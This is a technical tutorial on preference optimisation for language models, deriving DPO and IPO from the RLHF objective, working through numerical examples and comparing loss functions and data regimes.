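# Identity preference optimisation and related objectives: offline, online and with weak labels

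## What preference optimisation trains, and from what data

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, and training then shifts the model towards the better one. Developers usually apply it to a model that has already learned to predict text and imitate good answers. Comparisons are convenient because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way to use comparisons, first trains a separate model to score responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without that scoring model. Their method is called DPO, and identity preference optimisation (IPO) is one of many related methods.

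Suppose a labeller sees the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and two responses. Response A is "About ten minutes from the moment the water boils, then straight into cold water." Response B is "That depends on the egg." The labeller picks A. The dataset now holds the prompt x, the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l, but not how much better A was or whether the next labeller would have agreed. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explicitly treats each recorded label as one draw from the probability that a randomly picked person prefers one response to the other. A pair on which people split 60 to 40 can therefore produce the same record as a pair on which everybody agrees.

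The model being trained is called the policy (a term from reinforcement learning) and written π. It is a probability distribution over responses. The probability π(y | x) of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so practitioners work with natural logarithms, measured in nats. A response with log-probability −14 has probability e^−14, a little under one in a million. Training also uses a frozen model, the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model as it was before preference training began.

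### The two-stage method

The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). The labels contain no such numbers, only choices, so the method needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

p(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. The assumption is strong because it gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a population that on the whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also leaves the rewards partly undetermined, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a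 prompt does not change the differences between them or the predicted probabilities.

In the second stage the policy learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from where it started. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π.

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from the policy. At 2 nats, a typical response from the policy is about seven times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The objective subtracts this divergence, multiplied by the regularisation strength τ, from the reward; many papers and software libraries write β for τ. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Because text consists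 of discrete tokens, gradients cannot pass through the sampling step, so this stage uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This requires sampling from the policy throughout training and keeping several large models in memory.

Yet the objective has an exact solution on paper:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x).

Dividing the objective by −τ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and collecting terms gives KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

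The factor π_ref(y | x) is the response's probability under the reference policy. If it is zero, the response keeps probability zero whatever its reward. The factor exp(r(x, y) / τ) scales that probability according to the reward. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Changing τ can change which answer the trained policy favours, even when the labels and rewards stay the same. Suppose that the reference policy gives the helpful answer about eggs a log-probability of −14 and the evasive one −11, and that the reward model scores the helpful answer one point higher. Under the reference policy, the evasive answer is about 20 times as likely, partly because it is shorter. With τ = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the helpful answer by e, about 2.7, and the evasive answer is still about seven times as likely.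 With τ = 0.1, it multiplies them by e^10, about 22,000, and the helpful answer becomes about 1,100 times as likely as the evasive one.

### From reward differences to log-ratio gaps

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round this by using the formula in the other direction, to express the reward through the policy:

1. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x).
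2. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both and cancels: r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = τh.
3. Put this difference into the Bradley–Terry model: p(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(τh).
4. Replace the unknown π* by the policy in training and fit it to the labels by minimising −log σ(τh).

The quantity h is the log-ratio gap,

h = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

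DPO's implicit reward margin measures how much more the policy favours the chosen over the rejected response than the reference policy does. Computing it takes four log-probabilities and no reward model, and training requires no sampling. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's reward parameterisation can represent every reward function compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classes DPO as one of the "direct alignment algorithms", which pursue the RLHF objective using the same preference data.

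Here is the egg example again, some way into training, with invented log-probabilities.

| | Chosen (A) | Rejected (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −14.0 | −11.0 |
| Log-probability under the current policy | −13.2 | −12.7 |
| Log-ratio, policy against reference | +0.8 | −1.7 |

The gap is h = 0.8 − (−1.7) = 2.5 nats. With τ = 0.1, τh is 0.25, σ(0.25) is 0.562, and the DPO loss is −log 0.562 = 0.576. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical, h is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. So the loss has fallen, and by the usual criterion the policy now ranks this pair correctly.

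But the policy still gives the wrong answer, B, a higher log-probability (−12.7) than A (−13.2), which makes B about 1.6 times as likely. A positive h means only that the ratio of A's probability to B's is higher than under the reference. It doesn't show how much of that change came from raising A and how much from lowering B. Most of the 2.5 nats here came from lowering B. Log-probabilities of −15.0 for A and −14.5 for B would give the same gap and the same loss, even though A, the chosen answer, would be less likely than when training began.

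The gradient of the loss has two terms, both weighted by τσ(−τh). One pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up, and the other pushes that of the rejected response down. Both log-probabilities depend on the same model parameters, so the terms interfere, and a step that widens the gap can still lower the chosen response's log-probability. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.050 to 0.044. It keeps shrinking as h grows but never reaches zero, so a pair that always carries the same label pushes h up indefinitely. IPO's squared loss instead has a finite target for h of 1/(2τ), which is 5 nats here.

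Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum. Azar and colleagues point out that the proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model exactly minimises its loss. Real training runs use finite data and stop early, so the two methods can produce different policies. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, add that there is no theorem for how much the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls.

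### Offline, online and refreshed data

The DPO loss can take any pair of responses, whether people or models wrote them, so whoever runs the training has to decide where the pairs should come from.

In offline training, the dataset is complete before the first update. In the simplest case Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy, have people label them, and train on the result. More often, a developer reuses a public dataset whose responses came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using that model as π_ref if it is available, and otherwise first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses to use as π_ref. Either way, the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, so after enough updates they may contain responses that the policy no longer generates.

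Online training draws new responses from the current policy, has a judge label them, updates the policy, and repeats. It tends to produce better policies because the comparisons are between responses the policy actually writes. The judge may be a person, a prompted language model, a reward model, or a preference model, which takes two responses and returns the probability that the first is preferred. In the instruction-following experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, an open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the policy's responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair. DPO removed the reward model from the loss, but set-ups like this one still use a reward model to label the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that online labelling costs money and takes computation, because the judge is needed repeatedly during training.

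Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range between online and offline training with one parameter, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Fully online training has s = 1 and offline training has s = ∞. They also ran settings of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used a coarser schedule, mixing existing data with one batch generated from the policy before training.

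The literature uses "online" and "offline" loosely. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) concedes in a footnote that much of what is called online preference learning is only partially online, since it collects data in batches after each model update. The related terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe which model wrote the responses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines data as on-policy when the model being trained generates it. A fixed dataset sampled from π_ref is therefore offline, but it is also on-policy at the first update.

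The reference policy may change as well. In the online runs of *Humanline* (2025), both the policy and the reference are loaded from the last checkpoint at the start of each training round. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in some runs and updated it together with the generating model in others. With a fixed reference, τ limits how far the policy moves from the original model, but with a moving one it limits only the movement since the reference was last updated, and small steps can add up over many rounds. Two online DPO runs with τ = 0.1 may therefore differ considerably in how far the policy can move from the original model.

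### Four ways in which supervision can be weak

So far we have assumed that the labels are sampled from the preferences the developer cares about. In practice, they often are not, or there are too few of them, and the remedy depends on the problem.

Random errors are mistakes unrelated to the content of the responses, as when a labeller gets tired or clicks the wrong button. Suppose that 73% of people prefer A, and that one label in five, picked at random, is flipped. The recorded share is then 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, about 64%. Most labels still favour A, but the reward difference they imply drops from 1 to 0.57. As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, collecting more of them will show which response is better, and anyone who knows the error rate can calculate the original difference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several losses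 and filters designed for such noise.

Systematic errors depend on the content. A labeller who is swayed by length may choose the longer response 60% of the time in cases where the shorter one is right. Collecting more labels only makes the 60% estimate more precise. Correcting for random errors makes the result worse, because someone who assumes that one label in five flips at random will adjust the 60% to 67% for the wrong answer. Correcting systematic errors requires information from outside the labels, such as a better judge for the affected cases or an explicit penalty on a known bias. Researchers treat random and systematic errors as separate problems. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) lists corrupted labels and verbosity separately in its title, and Liu and colleagues classify label noise under data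 quality and length bias under the properties of the trained model.

Honest disagreement is easy to confuse with both. If 30% of people prefer B, the labels that favour B are not mistakes, and a method that "corrects" them erases a minority view. With only one label per pair, it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether a label reflects a minority view or a mistake.

A weak annotator, one less capable or less reliable than the task demands, can make errors of both sorts. A strong annotator can solve this, but expert judgement is expensive, so there is usually too little of it. One remedy is to use a few expert judgements to guide a cheaper grader. In an experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for alignment research, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for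 the scarce expert. A second copy of Haiku graded the plans with the help of Opus's written comments. The training used reinforcement learning rather than a preference loss, but it has the same supervision problem and the same risk that the cheaper grader's systematic errors will enter the training signal.

Preference pairs can also be built without preference labels. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues used a program to check the final answer of each sampled solution against a known answer. A correct solution picked at random became the chosen response, and an incorrect one became the rejected response. Training skipped prompts on which the policy got everything right or everything wrong, since these yielded no pair. Most open-ended requests have no known answer to check against. SAPO, a method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, instead uses self-play to generate the rejected responses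 automatically, so nobody has to label pairs.

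## Deriving the identity preference loss

In a paper first posted in October 2023, Azar and colleagues traced the unlimited growth of the log-ratio gap h under DPO to the scale on which DPO measures preferences. They defined a family of objectives that allows different scales, showed that DPO belongs to it, and obtained IPO by choosing another scale.

### A family of objectives

Let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and let p*(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly picked person prefers y to y′. The argument applies to each prompt separately, so the formulas below leave out x. The general objective, Ψ-preference optimisation, maximises

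E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π and y′ sampled from μ.

Each response from the policy competes with a response from the data. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and it sets how much a given probability of winning is worth. Averaging over the opponents gives each response a single number,

g(y) = E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))], with y′ sampled from μ,

so the objective has the same form as the RLHF objective, with g in place of the reward. It also has the same kind of solution: π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(g(y) / τ).

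DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds, which is the inverse of the logistic function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p*(y ≻ y′) equals σ(r(y) − r(y′)), so taking the log-odds gives back r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus the mean reward of the data. That mean is the same for every y, so it does not affect the best policy. The log-odds objective therefore has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

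This equivalence requires the Bradley–Terry model to hold. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model holds only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triple of responses. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. The log-odds are 1.10 and 4.60, so the model requires log-odds of 5.69 for A over C, or 99.7%. If people actually prefer A to C 75% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs, even though the preferences consistently rank A above B and B above C. A larger network doesn't help, because the restriction comes from giving each response one score.

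### How certain preferences switch off the penalty

The log-odds scale stretches differences near certainty. Raising a probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. An objective on this scale therefore rewards a tiny gain in probability near certainty as much as a large gain near 50%.

On a single pair, the DPO loss reaches its minimum when τh equals the log-odds of the preference. If 80% of people prefer A, the log-odds are 1.39, so the best gap h is 13.9 nats at τ = 0.1 and 1.39 nats at τ = 1. Raising τ, the weight on the penalty, holds the policy closer to the reference, as it should. If everybody prefers A, the log-odds are infinite, so the best gap is infinite and the rejected response ends up with probability zero, however large τ is.

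Recorded preferences are often unanimous even though few real preferences are. If the population splits 80 to 20 on a pair, three labellers all agree about 52% of the time, and a single labeller's record is always unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that changing τ moves DPO's optimum between the reference policy and a policy that always gives the top response, provided that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. They add that this condition may not hold for data with one labelled pair per prompt, as in some public datasets.

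The two-stage method fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so in theory it has the same problem. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. If the reward difference stops growing at 3, the second stage multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e^(3/τ). This factor is 20 at τ = 1 and 1.35 at τ = 10, so τ has its intended effect again. Azar and colleagues regard this underfitting of the reward model as crucial to keeping an RLHF policy near its reference. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model, though stopping early can still reduce the problem.

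They also prove that DPO and the two-stage method share an optimum even when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some finite set of rewards minimises the reward-model loss. No finite set does so when the labels on an isolated pair are unanimous. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports, from an analysis of a single preference pair, that distilling a reward model into the policy helps to avoid such degenerate optima.

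### From win rates to a squared loss

IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives the method its name. Then g(y) is the win rate of y against μ, the average probability that y beats a response from the data. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so those of two responses differ by at most 1, and the best policy can change the odds between the responses, relative to the reference, by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). This limit, about 2.7 at τ = 1, holds however one-sided the labels are.

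According to Hu and colleagues, IPO starts from the ordinary RLHF objective with this win rate as the reward. A developer could estimate the win rates with a model and run reinforcement learning on them, but both steps are resource-intensive. The derivation below avoids them. In it, h(y, y′) is the log-ratio gap with y in the place of the chosen response.

1. Start from the optimum, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g(y) / τ) / Z.
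2. As in the derivation of DPO, compare two responses so that Z cancels: h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′)) / τ. The best policy satisfies this equation for every pair.
3. Combine the equations into one loss, the average of (h(y, y′) − (g(y) − g(y′)) / τ)² over pairs in which both responses come from μ. The loss is zero at π*.
4. Replace the unknown difference in win rates by a single label. Let I be 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 otherwise, and minimise the average of (h(y, y′) − I / τ)².
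5. Enter each recorded pair in both orders, once as (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with I = 0. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of h, so the average of the two terms is ½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²], which equals (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term does not depend on the policy. What remains is the IPO loss:

(h − 1/(2τ))², averaged over the recorded pairs.

Step 4 looks wrong at first. For a given pair, the label averages to p*(y ≻ y′), which is generally not the difference between the two win rates. The replacement works only on average over all pairs. Expanding the two squares gives the same h² term in both, plus terms without the policy, so the losses can differ only in the term where h multiplies the target. Write u(y) for log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), so that h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). With labels, the average of h · I is

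E[u(y) g(y)] − E[u(y′)(1 − g(y′))] = E[(2g(y) − 1) u(y)],

because y wins with average probability g(y), and when y′ is the second response, y beats it with average probability 1 − g(y′). With win rates, the average of h · (g(y) − g(y′)) is 2E[u(y) g(y)] − 2E[u(y)] E[g(y)]. Every comparison has one winner, so E[g(y)] is one half and the two expressions are equal.

For this to work, the gap h must split into a part for each response, which it does by definition, and the two responses must be drawn independently from the same distribution. A dataset that pairs the best and worst of several samples breaks the second condition, so the policy that minimises the loss on it may not be the one in step 1. Hu and colleagues also note that the step relies on the win rate being the reward and will not generally work for others.

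Published versions of the loss differ by a factor of τ. Azar and colleagues, in their conference paper, multiply the square by τ, while Hu and colleagues omit this factor. The factor doesn't move the minimum, but it scales the gradient. At the start of training, when h is 0, the derivative with respect to h is −1 with the factor and −1/τ without it. These differ a hundredfold at τ = 0.01, so a learning rate that suits one implementation may be far too high or too low for the other.

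In the egg example from the previous section, τ was 0.1 and the gap had reached 2.5 nats, half the target of 5. As the gap grows from 2.5 to 5 nats, DPO's gradient weight falls only from 0.044 to 0.038. IPO's gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, reaches zero at 5 nats and changes sign beyond it, so training reduces any gap that overshoots. At the target, the odds of the helpful answer over the evasive one have risen by a factor of e^5, about 148. The reference made the evasive answer 20 times as likely as the helpful one, so the helpful answer is now about seven times as likely.

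The role of τ is easiest to see with a linear policy. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that minimising the IPO loss then becomes an ordinary linear regression. If each row of a matrix X is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, the fitted coefficients are (1/(2τ)) (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ1, where 1 is a column of ones, so doubling τ halves every coefficient.

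One drawback of the target is that it measures movement from the reference, so a pair that the reference policy already ranks correctly, with the right odds, gets the same target as a pair that it ranks badly. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for a broad class of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under relatively mild assumptions, if a policy trained with such a loss improves on prompts where the reference was poor, it must get worse on prompts where the reference was already optimal.

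IPO also shares a restriction with the Bradley–Terry model, in that it gives each response a single number. It no longer assumes that preference probabilities follow a logistic curve, and the win rate is defined for any set of preferences. But if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, and the data contain all three equally often, every win rate is one half and the best IPO policy is the reference policy.

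### When the solution is unique

The loss in step 3 is zero at π*. Azar and colleagues prove that π* is its only minimum, local or global, if μ and π_ref give positive probability to exactly the same responses and the search covers only policies with that same set of possible responses. The proof expresses the policy in terms of logits, the unnormalised scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. Each h is a difference of logits plus a constant, so the loss is quadratic in the logits. The only direction in which it is flat is adding the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

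The paper's appendix shows what can happen without the condition. The reference policy gives each of three responses a probability of one third, and the data contain only the first two. The loss then fixes only the ratio between the first two probabilities. If the first response always beats the second and τ = 1, the ratio must be e^0.5, or about 1.65. The probabilities 0.62, 0.38 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 0.062, 0.038 and 0.9. Both policies minimise the loss, although the second produces the third response, which no labeller has seen, 90% of the time.

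Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) make this their main objection to both DPO and IPO in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. Both losses constrain only h. Jiang and colleagues argue that the data almost always contain too few constraints to determine the individual probabilities, and that the KL penalty then fails. Their method adds a term to maintain the likelihood of the reference policy's training data.

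The theorem also assumes that training can set each response's logit freely. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, and developers stop training early or penalise large weights. Hu and colleagues prove that under such constraints, the substitutions that connect certain DPO-type losses to the original objective no longer hold exactly. The derivation is therefore a reason to try the loss on a real model, but whether the resulting policy is close to π* has to be tested.

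### Two responses, worked through

Suppose the reference and the data both give two responses, A and B, a probability of one half each, and that everybody prefers A. Half of A's comparisons against the data are with B, and A wins all of them. The other half are with another copy of A, and A is counted as winning half of those. A's win rate is therefore 3/4, and B's is 1/4. The difference is one half, so h = 1/(2τ), which is the target in the loss, and the best policy gives A a probability of σ(1/(2τ)).

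If 80% of people prefer A, the difference in win rates is 0.3. The optimal gap is then 0.3/τ for IPO and 1.39/τ for DPO. The table shows the probability of A under each method's optimal policy.

| τ | IPO, all prefer A | DPO, all prefer A | IPO, 80% prefer A | DPO, 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 | over 0.999 |

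The last column shows that DPO responds well to τ when it has the true probabilities. The problem comes from records that make an 80% preference look like 100%, which produce the DPO results in the third column. These records also distort IPO's result, because IPO can't recover the missing 20%, but at τ = 1 they only change it from 0.57 to 0.62.

The table also shows that the same τ has different effects in the two methods. In this two-response case, DPO's gap is at least four times IPO's at the same τ, whatever the preference, so IPO will stay closer to the reference in any experiment that compares them at equal τ, even where DPO is working properly.

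### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on small bandit problems, in which a policy picks one of a fixed set of actions. The first had three actions and one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained a policy of three logits for 18,000 steps using Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01 and nine labels per batch, and repeated each setting with 10 random seeds. DPO converged to always picking a, whatever the value of τ. IPO kept some probability on all three actions when the regularisation was strong.

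For these data, the win rates against a uniform opponent are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The optimal IPO policy therefore picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1. The three gaps cannot all equal the target of 1/(2τ), because if a were 1/(2τ) above b and b were 1/(2τ) above c, a would be 1/τ above c, twice the target for that pair. The squared loss is smallest when the gap is two thirds of the target for the neighbouring pairs and four thirds for a against c. So when the same responses appear in several pairs, a correctly trained IPO policy can miss the target on every pair.

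The three labels could instead form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. DPO's loss then has a finite minimum at the reference policy, even though the observed preference for each pair is still 0 or 1. The loss has no finite minimum when some response, or group of responses, never loses to the rest. A prompt with only one labelled pair always meets this condition.

In the next experiment, Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove the probability of an action that never wins to zero at every τ, while under IPO the probability depended on τ. The dataset printed in the paper cannot produce this result. Its only two labels are a over b and b over a, so the third action, c, never appears. The softmax normaliser cancels in h, so the logit of c has zero gradient under both losses and stays where it started. The two labels also contradict each other, so both losses have their minimum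 at h = 0, which is the reference policy. A dataset with a third label, a over c, would fit the paper's description. DPO would then push the probability of c towards zero, and IPO at τ = 1 would leave it at 0.23. This third label is a guess at what the experiment used. The argument for the claim is sound, but the printed example does not demonstrate it.

A third experiment used the true preference probabilities below, with a uniform reference. Each entry is the probability that the action in the row beats the action in the column. The last two columns are calculated from these entries.

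| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Row sum | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 | −0.02 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 | −0.54 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 | −0.28 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.83 |

The first three actions form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO picks y4 and DPO picks y1, and they put DPO's choice down to the 99% win over y2. If training samples all pairs equally often, however, DPO's optimum also puts y4 first. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to each score s_i is zero, which means

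Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j p_ij.

The right-hand side is the row sum. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every action, so a higher row sum means a higher score. DPO's policy ranks the actions by score and IPO's by average win rate, which is the row sum divided by four, so both give the order y4, y1, y3, y2. Averaging the log-odds without assuming Bradley–Terry also puts y4 first, with an average of 0.82 against 0.60 for y1.

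This is a known result about Bradley–Terry models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves, following a 2024 theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, that the fitted rewards rank alternatives exactly by their Borda count, a voting score that adds up each alternative's wins over the others. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates the theorem with the condition that every pair has the same number of comparisons, and warns that it may fail otherwise. The condition matters because, when the model is wrong, the Bradley–Terry loss finds the closest fit to the preferences with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

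Uneven sampling could therefore explain the reported result. If the pair y1 and y2 is sampled more than about 22 times as often as each of the other pairs, solving the same equations with those weights puts y1 first for DPO, while IPO still puts y4 first. A small sample could also explain it, since y1 beats all three rivals about 6% of the time when each pair is labelled once. Azar and colleagues do not describe how they sampled the pairs in this experiment, so the matrix is not evidence that DPO generally favours an action with one lopsided win.

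The response IPO favours also depends on how the data were sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the sampling distribution and the reference policy. If nine in ten of the sampled responses were y2 and nearly all the rest were y1, y1's win rate would be about 0.94 and y4's about 0.75, and IPO would favour y1 as well. Under exact Bradley–Terry preferences, the ranking would not change with the sampling.

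The most informative experiment, in the appendix to Azar and colleagues' paper, has 1,000 equally good actions, a uniform reference, and 1,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs. The correct policy is the reference itself, but with so few labels, about 230 actions will win every comparison they appear in by chance, and about as many will lose every one. DPO concentrated on a few of these apparent winners and pushed the probabilities of the apparent losers to numerical zero, and raising τ made little difference. IPO also failed to recover the uniform policy at low τ, but it came close as τ rose. In a smaller version with 100 actions and between 100 and 1,000 labels, both methods approached the uniform policy as labels accumulated, and IPO needed only a fraction as many.

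These runs support the central claim that, with sparse, one-sided labels, τ controls how far IPO moves from the reference but has little effect on how far DPO moves. They are weaker evidence that IPO learns more efficiently. The correct policy was the reference itself, so any method that moves less will score better, and at equal τ IPO moves less by construction. None of the experiments involved a language model, and Azar and colleagues leave that test to future work.

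## Choosing among the preference losses

The DPO and IPO losses both depend on the policy only through the log-ratio gap h, but they apply different functions to it. Many other functions would also work, and *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) builds a family of losses from them. Each loss averages f(z) over the recorded pairs, where z = τh and f is convex with a negative slope at z = 0. The negative slope makes the first update widen the gap in favour of the chosen response.

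### Losses borrowed from classification

Tang and colleagues treat reward modelling as a classification problem in which the model predicts which of two responses the labeller chose. The number of wrong predictions changes only in jumps, so it gives no usable gradient. Statisticians therefore minimise a substitute loss that has one, and logistic regression, support vector machines and least squares each use a different substitute. With τh in place of the reward difference, these become the losses of DPO, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) and IPO respectively. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest possible loss is the one that two-stage RLHF would reach if it fitted its reward model with the same loss function f.

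The slope of f determines how hard training pushes on a pair. A negative slope widens the gap and a positive one narrows it.

| Loss | f(z) | Slope at z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^−z) | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | −1 | jumps from −1 to 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | −8 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | −8 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
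| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^z)² | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.004 |

Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the overall scale of the gradient, so the important difference between the losses is how the slope varies along a row. For a pair that is already well separated, at z = 3 (a gap of 30 nats when τ = 0.1), DPO keeps widening the gap, with a slope about a tenth as steep as for a new pair. The hinge loss has no effect on the pair unless other updates bring z back below 1. IPO narrows the gap, with a slope twice as steep as for a new pair. This keeps the policy near the reference, but updating on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly can disturb other pairs, because they all share the same parameters. The truncated squared loss widens the gap towards the target as IPO does, but never narrows it once the pair is past the target.

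At z = −3, the policy has moved against the label. The pair may be hard to learn, or the label may be wrong. The squared loss is four times as steep here as it is for a new pair, at z = 0, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. The Savage loss is nearly flat here, so such pairs have little influence. Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses, but it is not convex below z = −0.69. A convex loss with a negative slope at zero can't flatten out in this way, because its slope must be at least as steep at every negative z.

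Tang and colleagues and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) write the squared loss as (z − 1)², which puts its target at h = 1/τ. That is twice the target of 1/(2τ) used by Azar and colleagues, so a τ of 1 in Tang and colleagues' experiments corresponds to 0.5 in the usual form of IPO.

The smooth losses are hard to distinguish when the policy is close to the reference, because z is then small and f(z) is approximately f(0) + f′(0)z + ½f″(0)z². This quadratic is smallest at z = 2 for the logistic loss and at z = 1 for the squared loss. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves like the squared loss with half of DPO's τ, or like IPO in its usual form with a quarter of DPO's τ.

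The z² term keeps an offline policy near its reference by penalising h² on the recorded pairs. This differs from the KL penalty of the RLHF objective, whose gradient corresponds to a similar squared penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with mixtures of Gaussians in which the offline penalty has local minima far from the reference. In their language-model runs, the offline penalty and the KL divergence rose together while the policy stayed close to the reference, but the relationship weakened when τ was small and the policy moved further. The KL divergence therefore still needs to be measured on the policy's own samples, whichever f is used.

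### Similar results once τ is tuned

To compare the losses, Tang and colleagues trained summarisation policies on a public dataset of human comparisons, using a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of the true preferences. For each loss they tried a range of τ and two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps, and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. This is the usual sign of over-optimisation, in which the training signal keeps improving while true quality declines. The win rates for the different losses peaked at similar heights and similar divergences, and the curves were much alike overall.

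The squared and truncated squared losses reached those peaks at τ of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. As in the two-response example, equal τ does not mean equal regularisation. A second evaluation, in which a prompted PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries, also found similar peaks, with τ between 0.1 and 1 for all the losses. The squared and truncated squared losses peaked at the same τ and kept the divergence similarly low when τ was large, which suggests that IPO's narrowing of well-separated pairs made little difference on this task.

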